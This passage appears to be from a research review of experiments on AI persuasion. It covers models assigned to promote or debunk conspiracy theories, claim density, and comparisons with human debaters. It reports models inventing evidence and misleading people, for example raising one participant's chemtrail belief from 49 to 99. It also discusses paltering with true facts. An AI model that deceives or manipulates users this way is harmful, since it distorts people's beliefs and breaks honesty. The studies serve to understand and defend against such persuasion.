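Opinions may also drift without any argument. If they would have moved d points towards the truth anyway, this drift adds d to T and subtracts d from F, which inflates the truth advantage by 2d. A control group is therefore even more useful here than in an experiment where the AI argues only one side.

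### Conspiracy theories people were unsure about

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. Participants rated their confidence that it was true from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true), and only those who answered between 25 and 75 continued. The researchers then randomly assigned an AI to argue for or against the theory. The two audiences were alike, and because everyone was unsure, the AI could push anyone in either direction.

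Each conversation opened with the participant's own description of the theory. In most of the experiments, the researchers told the AI to argue as a confident expert and allowed it to invent evidence for either side. People sent four or five messages on average, usually over five to ten minutes, and then rated the theory again. One participant first gave a rating of 49 to the claim that the government spreads "chemtrails" from aircraft to control people's behaviour, then raised it to 99 after OpenAI's GPT-4o supplied some made-up evidence.

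An automated fact-checker judged 91 per cent of the chosen theories false and 2 per cent true, so arguing against a theory nearly always meant arguing for the truth. The first version of *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* covered three experiments with 2,724 people, all using GPT-4o. The researchers removed almost all the safeguards from a copy of the model for the first experiment, used the standard model for the second, and told the standard model to use only accurate and truthful arguments for the third. The table gives the later version's average shifts in points, with 95 per cent margins for the truth advantage. The margin in the last row is calculated from the published test.

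| | Arguing against the theory (T) | Arguing for it (F) | Truth advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | 12.1 | 13.6 | −1.5 (−4.0 to 1.0) |
| Standard model | 12.9 | 11.9 | 1.0 (−1.7 to 3.6) |
| Accurate arguments only | 11.0 | 4.6 | 6.4 (3.4 to 9.5) |

The first two experiments found no evidence of a truth advantage, and they were large enough to make a big one unlikely. OpenAI's ordinary safeguards made little difference, as the standard model tried to persuade people of the conspiracy theory in 97 per cent of the conversations where it was told to.

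These experiments had no control group. Costello and colleagues relied instead on earlier studies in which people who talked to an AI about something unrelated hardly changed their minds about conspiracy theories. If people had drifted 1 point towards disbelief on their own, each truth advantage in the table would be 2 points too high.

In the second experiment, people's opinions moved about as far when the AI argued for a theory as when it argued against one, even though its claims for theories were much less accurate. The automated checker gave those claims an average accuracy of 67.5 out of 100, compared with 87 for the claims against theories. About 23 per cent of the claims for theories were plainly false, compared with 4.5 per cent of the claims against them.

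People may still have been responding to the evidence, since an invented study sounds just like a real one and people can't check a dozen claims in five minutes. On the Bayesian account of sources, someone who thinks the AI is reliable *should* change their mind as much for an invented study as for a real one, so any mistake they made was in trusting the AI.

### What the averages hide

Equal averages can come from different patterns of change. In the first experiment, 16 per cent of people moved 40 points or more when the AI argued against their theory, compared with 7 per cent when it argued in favour. Arguing for a theory tended to persuade many people that it might have some truth to it, while arguing against one tended to persuade fewer people, but those people abandoned it almost entirely. Costello and colleagues suggest that truth may have an advantage in producing large changes of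 mind.

The scale could explain part of this difference. Someone who starts above 60 can't go up by 40 points, and someone who starts below 40 can't go down by 40. The average starting point was 55, so more people probably had room for a large fall than for a large rise. Researchers could check this by comparing only people who started between 40 and 60. The pattern appeared again in a later experiment with other AI systems, so it's unlikely to be due to chance.

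People also thought the misleading arguments were better. In the first experiment, participants rated the AI's arguments 4.11 on a scale from 1 to 5 when it promoted a conspiracy theory and 3.84 when it argued against one. They also said the AI gave them more new information and was less adversarial when it promoted the theory, and their trust in AI rose more. A researcher who pretested arguments on these people and kept the ones they rated strongest would have ended up with mostly arguments for conspiracy theories.

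Some of this has an innocent explanation. Participants had picked theories they found partly believable, so an AI that defended the theory took their suspicion seriously, while an AI that attacked it told them they had been fooled. The result should still worry anyone who wants to use people's satisfaction with an AI as a sign that it is helping them reason.

Corrections worked well, at least at first. After the misleading conversations, participants learned that the AI might have lied, and a second AI then corrected the false claims one by one. In the first experiment, this lowered belief by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its original level. The participant whose belief in chemtrails had risen from 49 to 99 finished at 10.

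That is encouraging, but the second AI was also trying to persuade people, and it spoke last. A better comparison is with people who talked only to an AI that argued against their theory. Their belief fell by 12.1 points, so people who were misled and then corrected ended up believing the theory about 6 points more than people who were never misled. In the second experiment, the gap was almost 10 points. Some of this gap may not be a lingering effect of the lies, because the correcting AI had to rebut only particular claims, not the whole theory.

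The researchers also measured belief immediately after the correction, so they couldn't have seen a sleeper effect.

### An AI that has to be accurate

Truth had a clear advantage only in the third of the three experiments. Instructing the AI to be accurate barely reduced its success in arguing against conspiracy theories, but cut its success in promoting them by more than half. The instruction also made the two sides nearly equal in accuracy, with average scores of 90 for claims against the theories and 86 for claims in favour.

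It would be natural to conclude that people noticed how little real evidence there was for the theories. But much of the difference came from conversations in which the AI didn't do what it was told. In 14.8 per cent of the conversations where it should have promoted the theory, it failed to, and often argued against the theory instead. Belief in those conversations fell by 14.4 points. For the overall average to be a rise of about 4.6 points, belief in the remaining conversations must have risen by about 7.8:

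0.852 × 7.8 − 0.148 × 14.4 ≈ 4.5.

The AI's failure to follow instructions therefore accounts for about half of the 6.4-point truth advantage, and that half is unrelated to how well people judge arguments.

Selection could bias the estimate for the other half. The AI may have been more willing to promote theories with some merit, and these may have been easier to defend. Costello and colleagues therefore worked out how the AI would have responded in each conversation if given the opposite instruction, and kept only the conversations where it would have obeyed both. In these, the truth advantage was 3.1 points, with an uncertainty interval from 0.1 to 6.1. The analysis was exploratory, and the interval only just excludes zero.

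If the 3.1 points are real, people may have recognised that the case was weak, or the AI may have argued it less forcefully. One reason to favour the first explanation is that the AI was still fluent and still sounded like an expert. It could no longer make up evidence, which mattered far more when it argued for the theories than against them. *Just the Facts* (2026) tested changes to an AI's arguments *against* conspiracy beliefs and found that only telling it not to use evidence or reasoned counterargument clearly made it less persuasive. An accuracy rule similarly limits the evidence an AI can use to defend a false theory.

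Some evidence also suggests that people notice when a conclusion doesn't follow. In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024), people found an AI's deceptive explanations less credible when they were logically invalid, meaning that the conclusion could be false even if the explanation was true. Personal traits such as a habit of reflecting before answering didn't necessarily protect people from being deceived. An AI that has only real facts to support a false theory will often have to give a logically invalid argument.

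But there are also good reasons to suspect that the AI argued half-heartedly for the conspiracy theories. The researchers judged whether it had obeyed by its first substantial reply, so a conversation counted as obedient even if the AI began by making the case for a theory and then filled its later replies with caveats. This could easily have happened, because when the researchers read 60 of the disobedient conversations, they found that the AI often ended up arguing against the theory as it brought in accurate information. They had also told it to be both persuasive and logically accurate, and an AI that tries to be logically accurate can't argue wholeheartedly for most conspiracy theories. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, too, GPT-4.5 sometimes gave up when it had to defend a false answer.

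People probably weren't good at spotting falsehoods, since they barely reacted to a much larger difference in accuracy in the first two experiments. But they may still notice when evidence is missing. Someone who can't tell a fake study from a real one can still see that the AI hasn't cited any. If this is how people judge arguments, truth will have an advantage only when the speaker is honest, because a dishonest speaker can invent whatever evidence is missing.

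Testing the AI on real conspiracies could separate the two explanations. The US Public Health Service lied for decades to Black men with syphilis about their treatment, and the CIA tested LSD on people without their knowledge. An AI that tells only the truth has plenty of evidence for these. If it persuades people of them as well as it persuades people that false theories are false, then weak evidence probably made it less persuasive in the third experiment. If it also does badly with real conspiracies, it may avoid promoting anything that looks like a conspiracy theory. Only about 2 per cent of the theories in Costello and colleagues' experiments were true, which is far too few for this comparison.

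Researchers could also test how much half-heartedness weakens the AI's persuasion by having it argue *against* false theories in a hedged, reluctant tone while keeping all its evidence. If the hedging reduces the shift in opinion by 3 points or more, it could account for all of the remaining truth advantage.

### Misleading people with true facts

The AI evidently didn't need to tell many lies to raise belief in conspiracy theories. Costello and colleagues looked at the quarter of conversations in which its claims for a theory were most accurate, and belief still rose by 10.7 points in the first experiment, 11.5 in the second and 5.1 in the third.

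*Paltering* is using true statements to create a false impression. An AI could tell someone who worries about chemtrails that the government lied about syphilis and that the CIA secretly drugged people. Both statements are true and would pass a fact-check. But they would be true whether or not aircraft were spraying anything, so their likelihood ratio as evidence for chemtrails is close to 1. They do make the government seem sinister, and if the AI also leaves out the ordinary explanation of the trails, that water vapour from engines freezes in cold air, a listener may think the case is quite good.

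An accuracy rule therefore fails to catch omissions, just as a fact-check does. The advocate for the university exam could pass a fact-check without mentioning the tutorials. A better rule would tell the AI to include the facts that would most change the listener's mind if they knew them, but an AI that followed this rule would have trouble arguing for only one side.

Moral and political arguments are especially open to paltering, which is misleading people with true statements, because they often depend on which facts people have in mind. If one person hears ten true stories about cruelty on farms and another hears ten true stories about farmers who lost their livelihoods, they may form opposite views about meat.

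### When the AI refuses

In a fourth experiment with 1,272 people, Costello and colleagues used four newer AI systems with their standard safeguards and again allowed them to invent evidence.

| | Against the theory (T) | For the theory (F) | Truth advantage | False claims when arguing for the theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.1 | 23.2 | −6.1 | 41% |
| Grok 4 | 18.5 | 20.9 | −2.4 | 82% |
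| Gemini 3 Pro | 25.3 | 16.1 | 9.2 | 89% |

The three systems in the table differ in which side they argued better, but each figure comes from groups of about 160 people. By a rough calculation, the truth advantages have margins of error of 5 to 8 points either way, which is too wide to rank the systems by. On average across the three, truth had almost no advantage, as with GPT-4o. The shifts were larger than GPT-4o's, and the AI wrote about twice as many words per conversation.

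When told to promote a theory, the fourth system, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, did so in only 21 per cent of conversations, argued against the theory in 62.5 per cent, and refused in most of the rest. As a result, belief fell by 14 points among the people it was supposed to persuade. In the formula, F is −14, which by itself adds 14 points to the truth advantage.

That is a real benefit for someone deciding which AI system to use. But it doesn't show whether people can tell good arguments from bad ones, since hardly anyone heard GPT-5.2 make a case for a conspiracy theory. The same people might have believed a different system that told them the opposite. The benefit also depends on the company having trained its system to refuse the right things. If the company was wrong about some question, its system could produce an equally large "advantage" for the wrong answer.

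This is a particular problem for moral questions. If an AI system refuses to argue that eating meat is fine, or does so without enthusiasm, its users will move further towards vegetarianism than away from it. A researcher who saw only the shifts in opinion might conclude that the case for vegetarianism is better. Researchers therefore need to report how often the AI argued for its assigned side, and ask people who don't know its assigned side to rate how hard it tried.

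### Belief and public speech

In the fourth experiment, participants also wrote a pretend social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and said how likely they would be to share each one. On this measure, arguing for the truth worked much better. After an AI argued against the theory, the proportion of people who would publish a post supporting it fell by 24 percentage points, and the proportion who would publish a post opposing it rose by 22. When Claude or Grok argued for the theory, the proportion who would publish a supporting post rose by only 8 or 9 points, and neither increase was statistically significant.

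Beliefs moved about as far in both directions, so a difference in belief doesn't explain the gap. The gap was just as large among people whose beliefs hadn't moved towards the AI's position. Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more careful about what they say in public because spreading a falsehood can damage their reputation.

If so, people are protected by a claim's reputation, which isn't the same as its truth. It is embarrassing to be wrong about a conspiracy theory, but in a society where most people approve of something cruel, someone who has become convinced that it is wrong may be just as reluctant to say so. Public discussion would then filter out new moral views, whether good or bad. The posts were also imaginary, and people may behave differently with a real audience.

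### Quizzes with right answers

Conspiracy theories are an unusual subject, and nobody paid the participants to get them right. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) used a quiz of ten two-choice questions and paid people for correct answers. Some questions were ordinary trivia, some had an invented wrong answer (was the first person on the moon Neil Armstrong or Lassie Armstrong?), and some asked for a forecast, such as whether a share price would rise.

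Some people took the quiz alone. Others exchanged messages about each question with Claude 3.5 Sonnet or with another participant whom the researchers paid to be persuasive. The persuader had to argue for the right answer on a random selection of questions and for the wrong answer on the rest. A second study used the Chinese system DeepSeek v3 and replaced the forecasts with questions about finance and conspiracies. The people who took each quiz alone are the control group that Costello and colleagues' experiments lack.

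| Persuader | Correct when alone | When persuader was right | When persuader was wrong | Truth advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 70.2% | 82.4% | 55.1% | −2.9 points |
| Human | 70.2% | 78.0% | 62.4% | 0 points |
| DeepSeek | 75.3% | 83.6% | 57.8% | −9.2 points |

Both AI systems seem to have lowered people's accuracy more by arguing for wrong answers than they raised it by arguing for right ones. By a rough calculation, chance could easily explain the difference for Claude but probably not for DeepSeek. However, Liu and colleagues point out that quiz scores had more room to fall than to rise. If people already get 70 per cent of the questions right, a truthful persuader can add at most 30 percentage points, but a deceptive one can take away up to 70.

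One way to allow for this is to compare odds, as the Bayesian standard does, although this is only an approximation for a whole group's percentages. Claude doubled the odds of a correct answer, from about 2.4 to 1 to about 4.7 to 1, when it argued for the right answers. It divided the odds by 1.9 when it argued for wrong ones, so its truth advantage on this scale is almost exactly zero. DeepSeek multiplied the odds by 1.7 when arguing for right answers and divided them by 2.2 when arguing for wrong ones. It still did better with falsehoods, but the difference in odds is close to what chance could produce.

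Liu and colleagues also report that people chose the answer Claude argued for 89 per cent of the time when it was right and 46 per cent when it was wrong. People would have chosen the right answer about 70 per cent of the time without any help, so most of this 43-point gap existed before Claude said anything and isn't evidence of a truth advantage.

Part of Claude's success may have come from confident wording. It used words such as "definitely" and "completely" at a higher rate than the human persuaders did, and people who saw more of these words complied more. The researchers didn't assign the words at random, so something else that tends to accompany them may have persuaded people.

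Over the ten questions, the share of people who accepted Claude's wrong answers fell by about 1.6 percentage points per question. The share who accepted its right answers fell by only about 0.5 points per question, a decline that could be due to chance. If both trends are real, acceptance of right answers rose by roughly 10 points relative to acceptance of wrong ones between the first question and the last. The pattern was similar for DeepSeek, but there was no such change with human persuaders.

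This looks different from Jones and colleagues' result that people don't learn to distrust a misleading AI unless someone tells them the right answers. The difference could be that Jones and colleagues' puzzles were hard, whereas anyone who has heard of Neil Armstrong will notice when an AI recommends Lassie. People followed Claude 60.5 per cent of the time after they had stayed at least 80 per cent confident of a right answer it argued against, compared with 72.6 per cent otherwise. They were no harder for human persuaders to move, which suggests the drop didn't happen just because people who notice when an AI is wrong probably know more in general.

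The link that Jones and colleagues found between confidence and truth advantage also appears in the first conversations of their first two experiments, before the AI had any track record. In those conversations, which were about questions people had answered with great confidence, the AI won 84 per cent of disagreements when it argued for the truth and 57 per cent when it argued for a falsehood, a truth advantage of 27 points.

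This measurement differs somewhat from Costello and colleagues', because the AI always disagreed with the person it was talking to, so each side had a different audience. But it fits the other results. Truth had little or no advantage among people who were unsure about a conspiracy theory or a puzzle, and a large advantage among those with a firm view.

Costello and colleagues excluded everyone with a firm view, so their averages may understate how well the general public would resist a misleading AI. Researchers could run the same experiment on people with every level of confidence and randomly assign which side the AI argues, regardless of what each person believed at the start. Half the confident people would then talk to an AI that agreed with them, as many people already do.

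## Finding what does the persuading in an AI conversation

In a few minutes, an AI system can sympathise with someone, give them a dozen facts, tell them a story and sound like an expert. If the person then changes their mind, any of these could be the reason. Researchers can find out which ones matter by changing one of them and keeping the rest of the conversation as similar as they can.

### The conspiracy dialogues

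Much of this work grew out of the conspiracy experiment mentioned near the start, which Costello, Pennycook and Rand published in 2024 as *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*. They asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo then argued against the theory for three rounds, which took about eight minutes, while a control group talked to the same system about something else, such as cats and dogs. Belief fell by about 20 per cent. In the first of the two main studies, the fall was 16.8 points larger than in the control group on a scale from 0 to 100, and belief had not risen again two months later.

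Some details suggest that people were responding to reasons. A professional fact-checker rated 127 of 128 sampled AI claims as true and one as misleading. The elaboration likelihood model predicts that belief changes based on surface cues will fade, and these changes didn't. About 1 per cent of participants named a conspiracy that really happened, such as the CIA's drug experiments, and the AI didn't measurably reduce their belief. This result is consistent with truth-tracking, but it comes from only about 25 people, and the AI may have argued less hard against conspiracies it had learned were real.

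However, no group heard bad arguments, and every conversation mixed evidence with other things that could persuade people. Costello and colleagues acknowledged they couldn't confirm which psychological process was responsible.

### Taking out one ingredient

The same three researchers returned to this question in *Just the Facts*, with 1,290 people who believed a conspiracy theory. Each person talked with GPT-4 in one of eight versions of the experiment. Two versions changed only how the researchers measured belief, and made no clear difference. The table shows the other six.

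| Version | What was different | Average fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Nothing | 10.9 |
| No Facts | The AI had to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |
| Just-the-Facts | The AI had to inform people, not persuade them | 11.6 |
| Concise | The AI wrote about half as many words | 13.8 |
| Adversarial | The researchers presented the conversation as a debate | 11.9 |
| Overt | People knew beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |

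Removing the facts was the only change that made a clear difference. In a second study, with 903 people and the newer GPT-5.2, people's belief in their theory fell by 14.6 points after a conversation about it, 11.8 after a single message tailored to it, and 1.4 after a conversation about something else. A single message therefore achieved most of the effect of a conversation.

If belief would have drifted down by 1.4 points anyway, the baseline conversation in the first study lowered it by a further 9.5 points and the No Facts conversation by a further 2.4. About three quarters of the effect then depended on the AI giving evidence and reasons. This figure compares arguments with no arguments, whereas argument sensitivity compares strong arguments with weak ones, so it is not an argument sensitivity of 0.75. Someone who would believe any argument, however bad, could produce the same figure.

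The result is still useful because arguments don't always matter even this much. In Krügel and colleagues' footbridge experiment, people followed ChatGPT's moral advice just as readily without an argument. The conspiracy believers started out much surer (82 out of 100 on average), and the researchers had just asked them to explain their evidence. A bare statement that they were wrong gave them little reason to change their minds.

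In the No Facts version, the AI replaced evidence with stories, analogies and appeals to feeling. In 91 per cent of its opening messages, it asked people to think about those affected by the events, such as the victims and first responders of 9/11. People who have just set out their evidence may find this irrelevant or even manipulative. *Just the Facts* found a weak tendency for belief to fall less when the AI made more appeals of this kind, so these appeals may account for part of the 7-point gap. The instruction also removed facts, reasoning and citations together, so the experiment can't show which of them had helped to persuade people.

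The lack of a clear difference in the other versions is only limited evidence that those changes didn't matter, because the first study could reliably detect only differences of at least 6 or 7 points, more than half of the whole effect. Telling people that the AI is meant to change their minds could easily have reduced the effect by 2 or 3 points without the study reliably detecting it. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that disclosing persuasive intent reduces persuasion.

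Trust in the speaker seems to have helped a little. In three of the conspiracy experiments combined, people who trusted AI more changed their minds more, but belief still fell by 10.7 points among people with low trust. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (2025) varied the apparent source in an experiment on 955 people, and belief fell by a similar amount whether they thought they were talking to an AI or a human expert. That rules out special deference to machines, but people may still have been deferring to a source they saw as expert.

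### Voters

Removing facts also weakens an AI that campaigns for a politician. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned AI systems to argue for one of the two leading candidates in the 2024 American presidential election or the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. Participants knew the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). According to the psychology news site PsyPost, the AI lost more than half its persuasive power when the researchers stopped it from using facts and evidence.

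The two experiments agree surprisingly closely, given that choosing a candidate involves values and loyalties as well as beliefs about facts. But some of the "facts" were false, and in all three countries the AI made more inaccurate claims when it argued for the candidate on the right. Lin and colleagues' result therefore shows that voters responded to statements presented as evidence, but not that they responded to good evidence.

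### Counting claims

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, looked at how many facts an AI used, which is a finer comparison than taking out all the facts. Nearly 77,000 British adults each discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 AI models, which tried to persuade them of a particular position. The researchers randomly assigned each model one of eight instructions. These included concentrating on facts and evidence, telling stories, appealing to the person's moral values, listening before arguing, and a basic instruction to be as persuasive as possible.

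The instruction to use facts worked best, moving people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the basic instruction. Instructions to appeal to moral values or to listen first did worse than the basic instruction. Tailoring the argument to what the AI knew about the person added less than half a point on average.

The researchers then used GPT-4o to count the checkable claims in each conversation, which this report calls its *claim density*, and another version of GPT-4o to look them up. Professional fact-checkers gave similar answers on a sample of messages. Instructions that produced more claims also produced more persuasion. Each additional claim was associated with an average of 0.3 points more persuasion.

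They also estimated how persuasive an AI could be with the best combination of model, instructions and training. They used a machine-learning program to predict which combinations would work best, and measured how persuasive the AI was in the 500 conversations the program ranked highest.

| | Average set-up | Most persuasive set-up |
|---|---|---|
| Change in opinion (points) | 9.4 | 15.9 |
| Checkable claims per conversation | 5.6 | 22.1 |
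| Share of claims that were inaccurate | 16.0% | 29.7% |

The most persuasive set-up made about seven times as many inaccurate claims as the average one (roughly 6.6 against 0.9), but also over three times as many accurate ones (15.5 against 4.7). At 0.3 points each, these 16.5 extra claims would account for about 5 of the 6.5 extra points. Because both kinds of claim increased, the table alone can't show whether the inaccurate ones added to the persuasion.

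Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether false claims make an AI more persuasive by telling one model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, to make up information. It was no more persuasive than under the usual instruction to use facts. But the share of its claims that were inaccurate rose by only 2.5 percentage points, so the experiment was a weak test of the effect of lying. Across all the conditions, those with more inaccurate claims weren't more persuasive once the researchers adjusted for the total number of claims, which is a better reason to doubt that falsehoods helped. An AI may simply make false claims when it runs short of true ones.

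Claim density may rise without anyone asking for it. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* reused Hackenburg and colleagues' persuasion prompt on 60 of the same issues and counted 2.0 claims per message, compared with their 0.7. The most likely reason is that it used a newer model.

### Champion debaters

If an AI persuades people by producing many claims quickly, slowing it down should make it less persuasive. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tried slowing AI systems down after comparing their persuasiveness with that of 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters had helped choose the policy issues and had spent about eight hours preparing. They moved people's opinions by 8.3 points, and the AI systems moved them 4.6 points more.

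The AI wrote 294 words per message and replied in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took a minute and a half. In a second study, the researchers held some of the AI systems to about the debaters' message length and reply time. These restrictions cut the AI's claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12 and reduced its persuasive effect by 4.2 points. The estimated difference in persuasiveness between the restricted AI and debaters who had returned for further coaching was zero, with a margin of error of about 1.7 points either way.

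Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims predicted persuasiveness with an R² of 0.89. R² measures how closely points fit a line, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). The number of claims is on a logarithmic scale, so going from 5 claims to 10 counts as much as going from 10 to 20. When the researchers counted only accurate claims, R² fell to 0.75.

The R² of 0.89 is high, but it describes 13 group averages, not individual people, and the groups differed in much besides the number of claims. The restricted AI, for example, also wrote less and replied more slowly. When the researchers analysed words and claims together, claims were the better predictor. But the number of claims doesn't seem to explain all of the persuasion. Coaching added 1.6 claims to the debaters' conversations, a rise of 54 per cent, which implies that they ended up making only 4 or 5. The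 restricted AI made more than twice as many while writing a similar amount at a similar speed. If the number of claims had mattered as much here as it did when the researchers restricted the AI, the AI should have beaten the debaters by 3 or 4 points. Perhaps the debaters chose better claims, or people were responding partly to the length and pace of the messages.

### More evidence, or just more

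A higher claim density could persuade people in two ways. The extra claims may give them more evidence, in which case the opinion change can track the truth. Or people may take the number of claims itself as a sign that the case is strong, as students with no stake in the issue seem to have done in Petty and Cacioppo's 1984 experiment. In that case, bad arguments would have changed their opinions too, if there had been enough of them.

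On the Bayesian standard, independent claims add up even if each is very weak. Suppose each one is accurate and has a likelihood ratio of 1.05. A listener who starts 50 per cent sure should be 64 per cent sure after 12 such claims and 86 per cent sure after 37. The listener should still be 50 per cent sure after any number of irrelevant claims.

Wood and colleagues explain the effect of length by saying that people learn to expect more detail from a strong case. The same explanation may apply here. But an AI can produce 37 claims in minutes for almost any position, so a list of 37 is very weak evidence about which side is right. People who haven't noticed this will give an AI's long lists too much weight.

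*Just the Facts* provides the best evidence that content matters. If people respond mainly to the number of claims, making fewer should have made the AI less persuasive. The Concise version made a third fewer claims (17.7 per conversation, down from 26.2), yet it reduced belief slightly more. At 0.3 points per claim, its effect should have been about 2.6 points smaller, but the data are consistent with a loss of at most about 1.5. The gap between those figures is small, and the comparison is rough because the two studies counted claims differently and dealt with different subjects. On a logarithmic scale like the one in the debater study, the expected loss would be only about 1.5 points, which is just within the range consistent with the data.

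Not everything an AI states as fact is evidence. In the first study of *Just the Facts*, about 24 per cent of the AI's distinct claims were true-or-false statements with no real bearing on the theory, such as that Kennedy and his assassin were taken to the same hospital. Only 47 per cent were specific facts that might change someone's mind. Shorter answers may persuade just as well because the AI drops more of the filler. When it gave shorter answers, it dropped much of its friendliness but hardly any of its rebuttal.

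The best evidence that people respond to a cue is that they seem unable to tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones. In the debater study, the share of a debater's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether listeners felt that the debater had "lied or made things up". Inaccurate claims were associated with persuasion, and with listeners' sense of having learned a lot, about as strongly as accurate ones, so listeners can't have been weighing the claims very carefully.

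But this evidence is less decisive than it looks, because the researchers measured whether claims were true but not how much they would support the conclusion if they were. Listeners who trust the speaker may be moved by a made-up figure because it would be good evidence if it were real, as with the invented studies in the experiments on promoting conspiracy theories. They may still be ignoring irrelevant figures.

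Other findings fit both readings:

- **Ratings.** When the researchers restricted the AI, listeners rated its arguments 11.8 points weaker and felt they had learned 11.8 points less. Their sense of being understood fell by only 6.8. The arguments may really have been weaker, or people may have judged them by their number.
- **Knowledge.** The AI's lead over humans was smaller among people who already knew more about the issue. They may have relied less on the number of claims, as Wood and colleagues' knowledgeable readers did with length, or they may have heard the facts before.
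- **Speed.** Long messages that arrive at once leave less time to think of objections, which could help weak arguments as distraction does. But a fast AI can also present more good evidence in the time available.

How long the effects lasted doesn't settle what persuaded people either. In the debater study, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. The elaboration likelihood model predicts such a drop if people were responding to a cue. But the human persuaders' effect fell by at least as large a share, from 7.3 points to 0.4, though they had made far fewer claims. About a third of the effects on voters remained after more than a month, according to a summary of *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*. Voters hear from the other side all the time, so even a well-supported opinion may not last through an election campaign.

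Hackenburg and colleagues say that their data can't separate these explanations. They also suggest that an AI that makes more claims is more likely to include the one that matters to a particular listener. If each claim has a 5 per cent chance of being that one, the chance of including it is 46 per cent with 12 claims and 85 per cent with 37. A listener persuaded this way responds to content, but only to one claim out of the 37, and that claim needn't be a good one.

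### Why a correlation can't decide

In the study of 707 issues, the researchers randomly assigned the AI's instructions, so the instruction to use facts did make the AI more persuasive. But they didn't randomly assign the number of claims. The instruction increased that number, and it also changed how specific the AI was, how relevant its points were, how often it mentioned sources and how much it sounded like an expert. Any of these other changes, rather than the number of claims, could have made the AI more persuasive.

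Even if only the number of claims changed, the total amount of evidence would still rise with it. Suppose three instructions lead an AI to make 5, 10 and 20 claims, each about equally relevant. The AI then provides twice as much evidence under the second instruction as under the first, and four times as much under the third. A person who adds up the evidence and a person who only counts the claims will both be moved most by the third instruction and least by the first. More conversations of the same kind would measure the correlation more precisely but wouldn't show which kind of person is more common.

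### Crossing number with strength

Researchers can separate the effect of the number of claims from the effect of their strength by varying each independently. *Just the Facts* calls for experiments that vary the amount, selection and sourcing of evidence in combination, but none of the studies above did this.

Suppose an AI argues for a ban on keeping pigs in narrow crates. It gives each person either 4 or 16 claims, which are either all strong or all weak. The strong claims report careful comparisons of crated and uncrated pigs, and the weak ones report evidence such as one farmer's impression that his pigs were unhappy. A fifth group gets the 4 strong claims plus 12 facts that sound relevant but aren't, such as how many pigs the country exports and when farmers there first used crates. A control group talks about gardening. The figures below are invented and show each group's shift in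 opinion, in points, compared with the control group.

| | If people weigh the evidence | If people count the claims |
|---|---|---|
| 4 strong claims | 6 | 5 |
| 16 strong claims | 12 | 12 |
| 4 weak claims | 1 | 5 |
| 16 weak claims | 3 | 12 |
| 4 strong claims and 12 irrelevant facts | 6 | 12 |

In both columns, 16 strong claims beat 4, which is roughly all that existing studies have established. The last two rows are more informative. If people weigh evidence, irrelevant facts should add nothing, and might even make the case less persuasive if people average the strength of what they hear. If people just count claims, the irrelevant facts should persuade them as much as 12 more good reasons would.

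The actual result will probably fall between the columns. With 1,000 people in each group, and answers that vary about as much as in the earlier meat example, the experiment would measure the effect of the irrelevant facts to within about 1.4 points. That would take 6,000 people, less than a tenth as many as in the study of 707 issues.

Every claim should be true, so that strength doesn't get mixed up with accuracy, and raters who disagree about the ban should judge the claims beforehand. The versions with 4 claims should explain each one more fully, so that all the messages are the same length and take the same time to read. The AI should choose its claims from a fixed list, because otherwise it would probably add a good argument to the weak version when someone asked a sensible question. The researchers would still need to count the claims afterwards, because AI systems follow such instructions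 only loosely. In the debater study, for example, the researchers had to reset each model's target length every day to keep its average close to the debaters'.

A seventh group could test whether people need only the one claim that matters to them. A week earlier, the researchers would ask everyone what would change their mind about the crates, and this group would hear only the 4 strong claims closest to their answers. If those 4 persuade people as well as 16 do, a long list works mostly by raising the chance that it includes a claim that matters to the person. An AI could then persuade people with far fewer claims by first asking what would change their mind.

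## Judging a shift in public values

Suppose an AI company has to decide whether to train its next system to share the public's new view of farm animals. A survey asked the same people twice, two years apart, to rate their support for legal protection of farm animals from 0 to 100. Average support rose by 8 points among people who regularly talk with AI systems and by 2 points among people who don't, though the two groups were similar in age, education, income and politics. All the figures in this example are invented.

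### How much the AI caused

The 6-point gap between the two groups can't be taken as the effect of AI, because people chose whether to use it. Users may be more open to new ideas than non-users of the same age and politics, and might have changed their views more even without AI. Some may have started asking an AI about farming because they were already uneasy about farming. The gap could also understate the effect. If users told their non-user friends what they had read, part of the non-users' 2-point change came from AI.

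In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll and colleagues define influence by comparing a person's preferences with how they would have developed if the AI had done nothing. Researchers can estimate this influence with a randomised trial. For example, they could recruit 10,000 people who already use AI systems and randomly give half of them a version that suggests a web search when asked about farm animals but answers all other questions. Qiu and colleagues suggest that researchers outside the AI companies could run such trials with a browser extension that alters what a chatbot writes.

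Suppose the trial finds that the conversations raised support by 4 points more than a web search did. This figure depends on the comparison, since a web search can change minds too. *Constructive Alignment* (2026), a proposal for governing how AI systems change people's preferences, notes that the right baseline depends on the context, and that for education it might be a human tutor. If talking to a friend would have raised support by 3 points more than a web search did, the AI raised it by only 1 point more than a friend would have.

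### Two possible follow-ups

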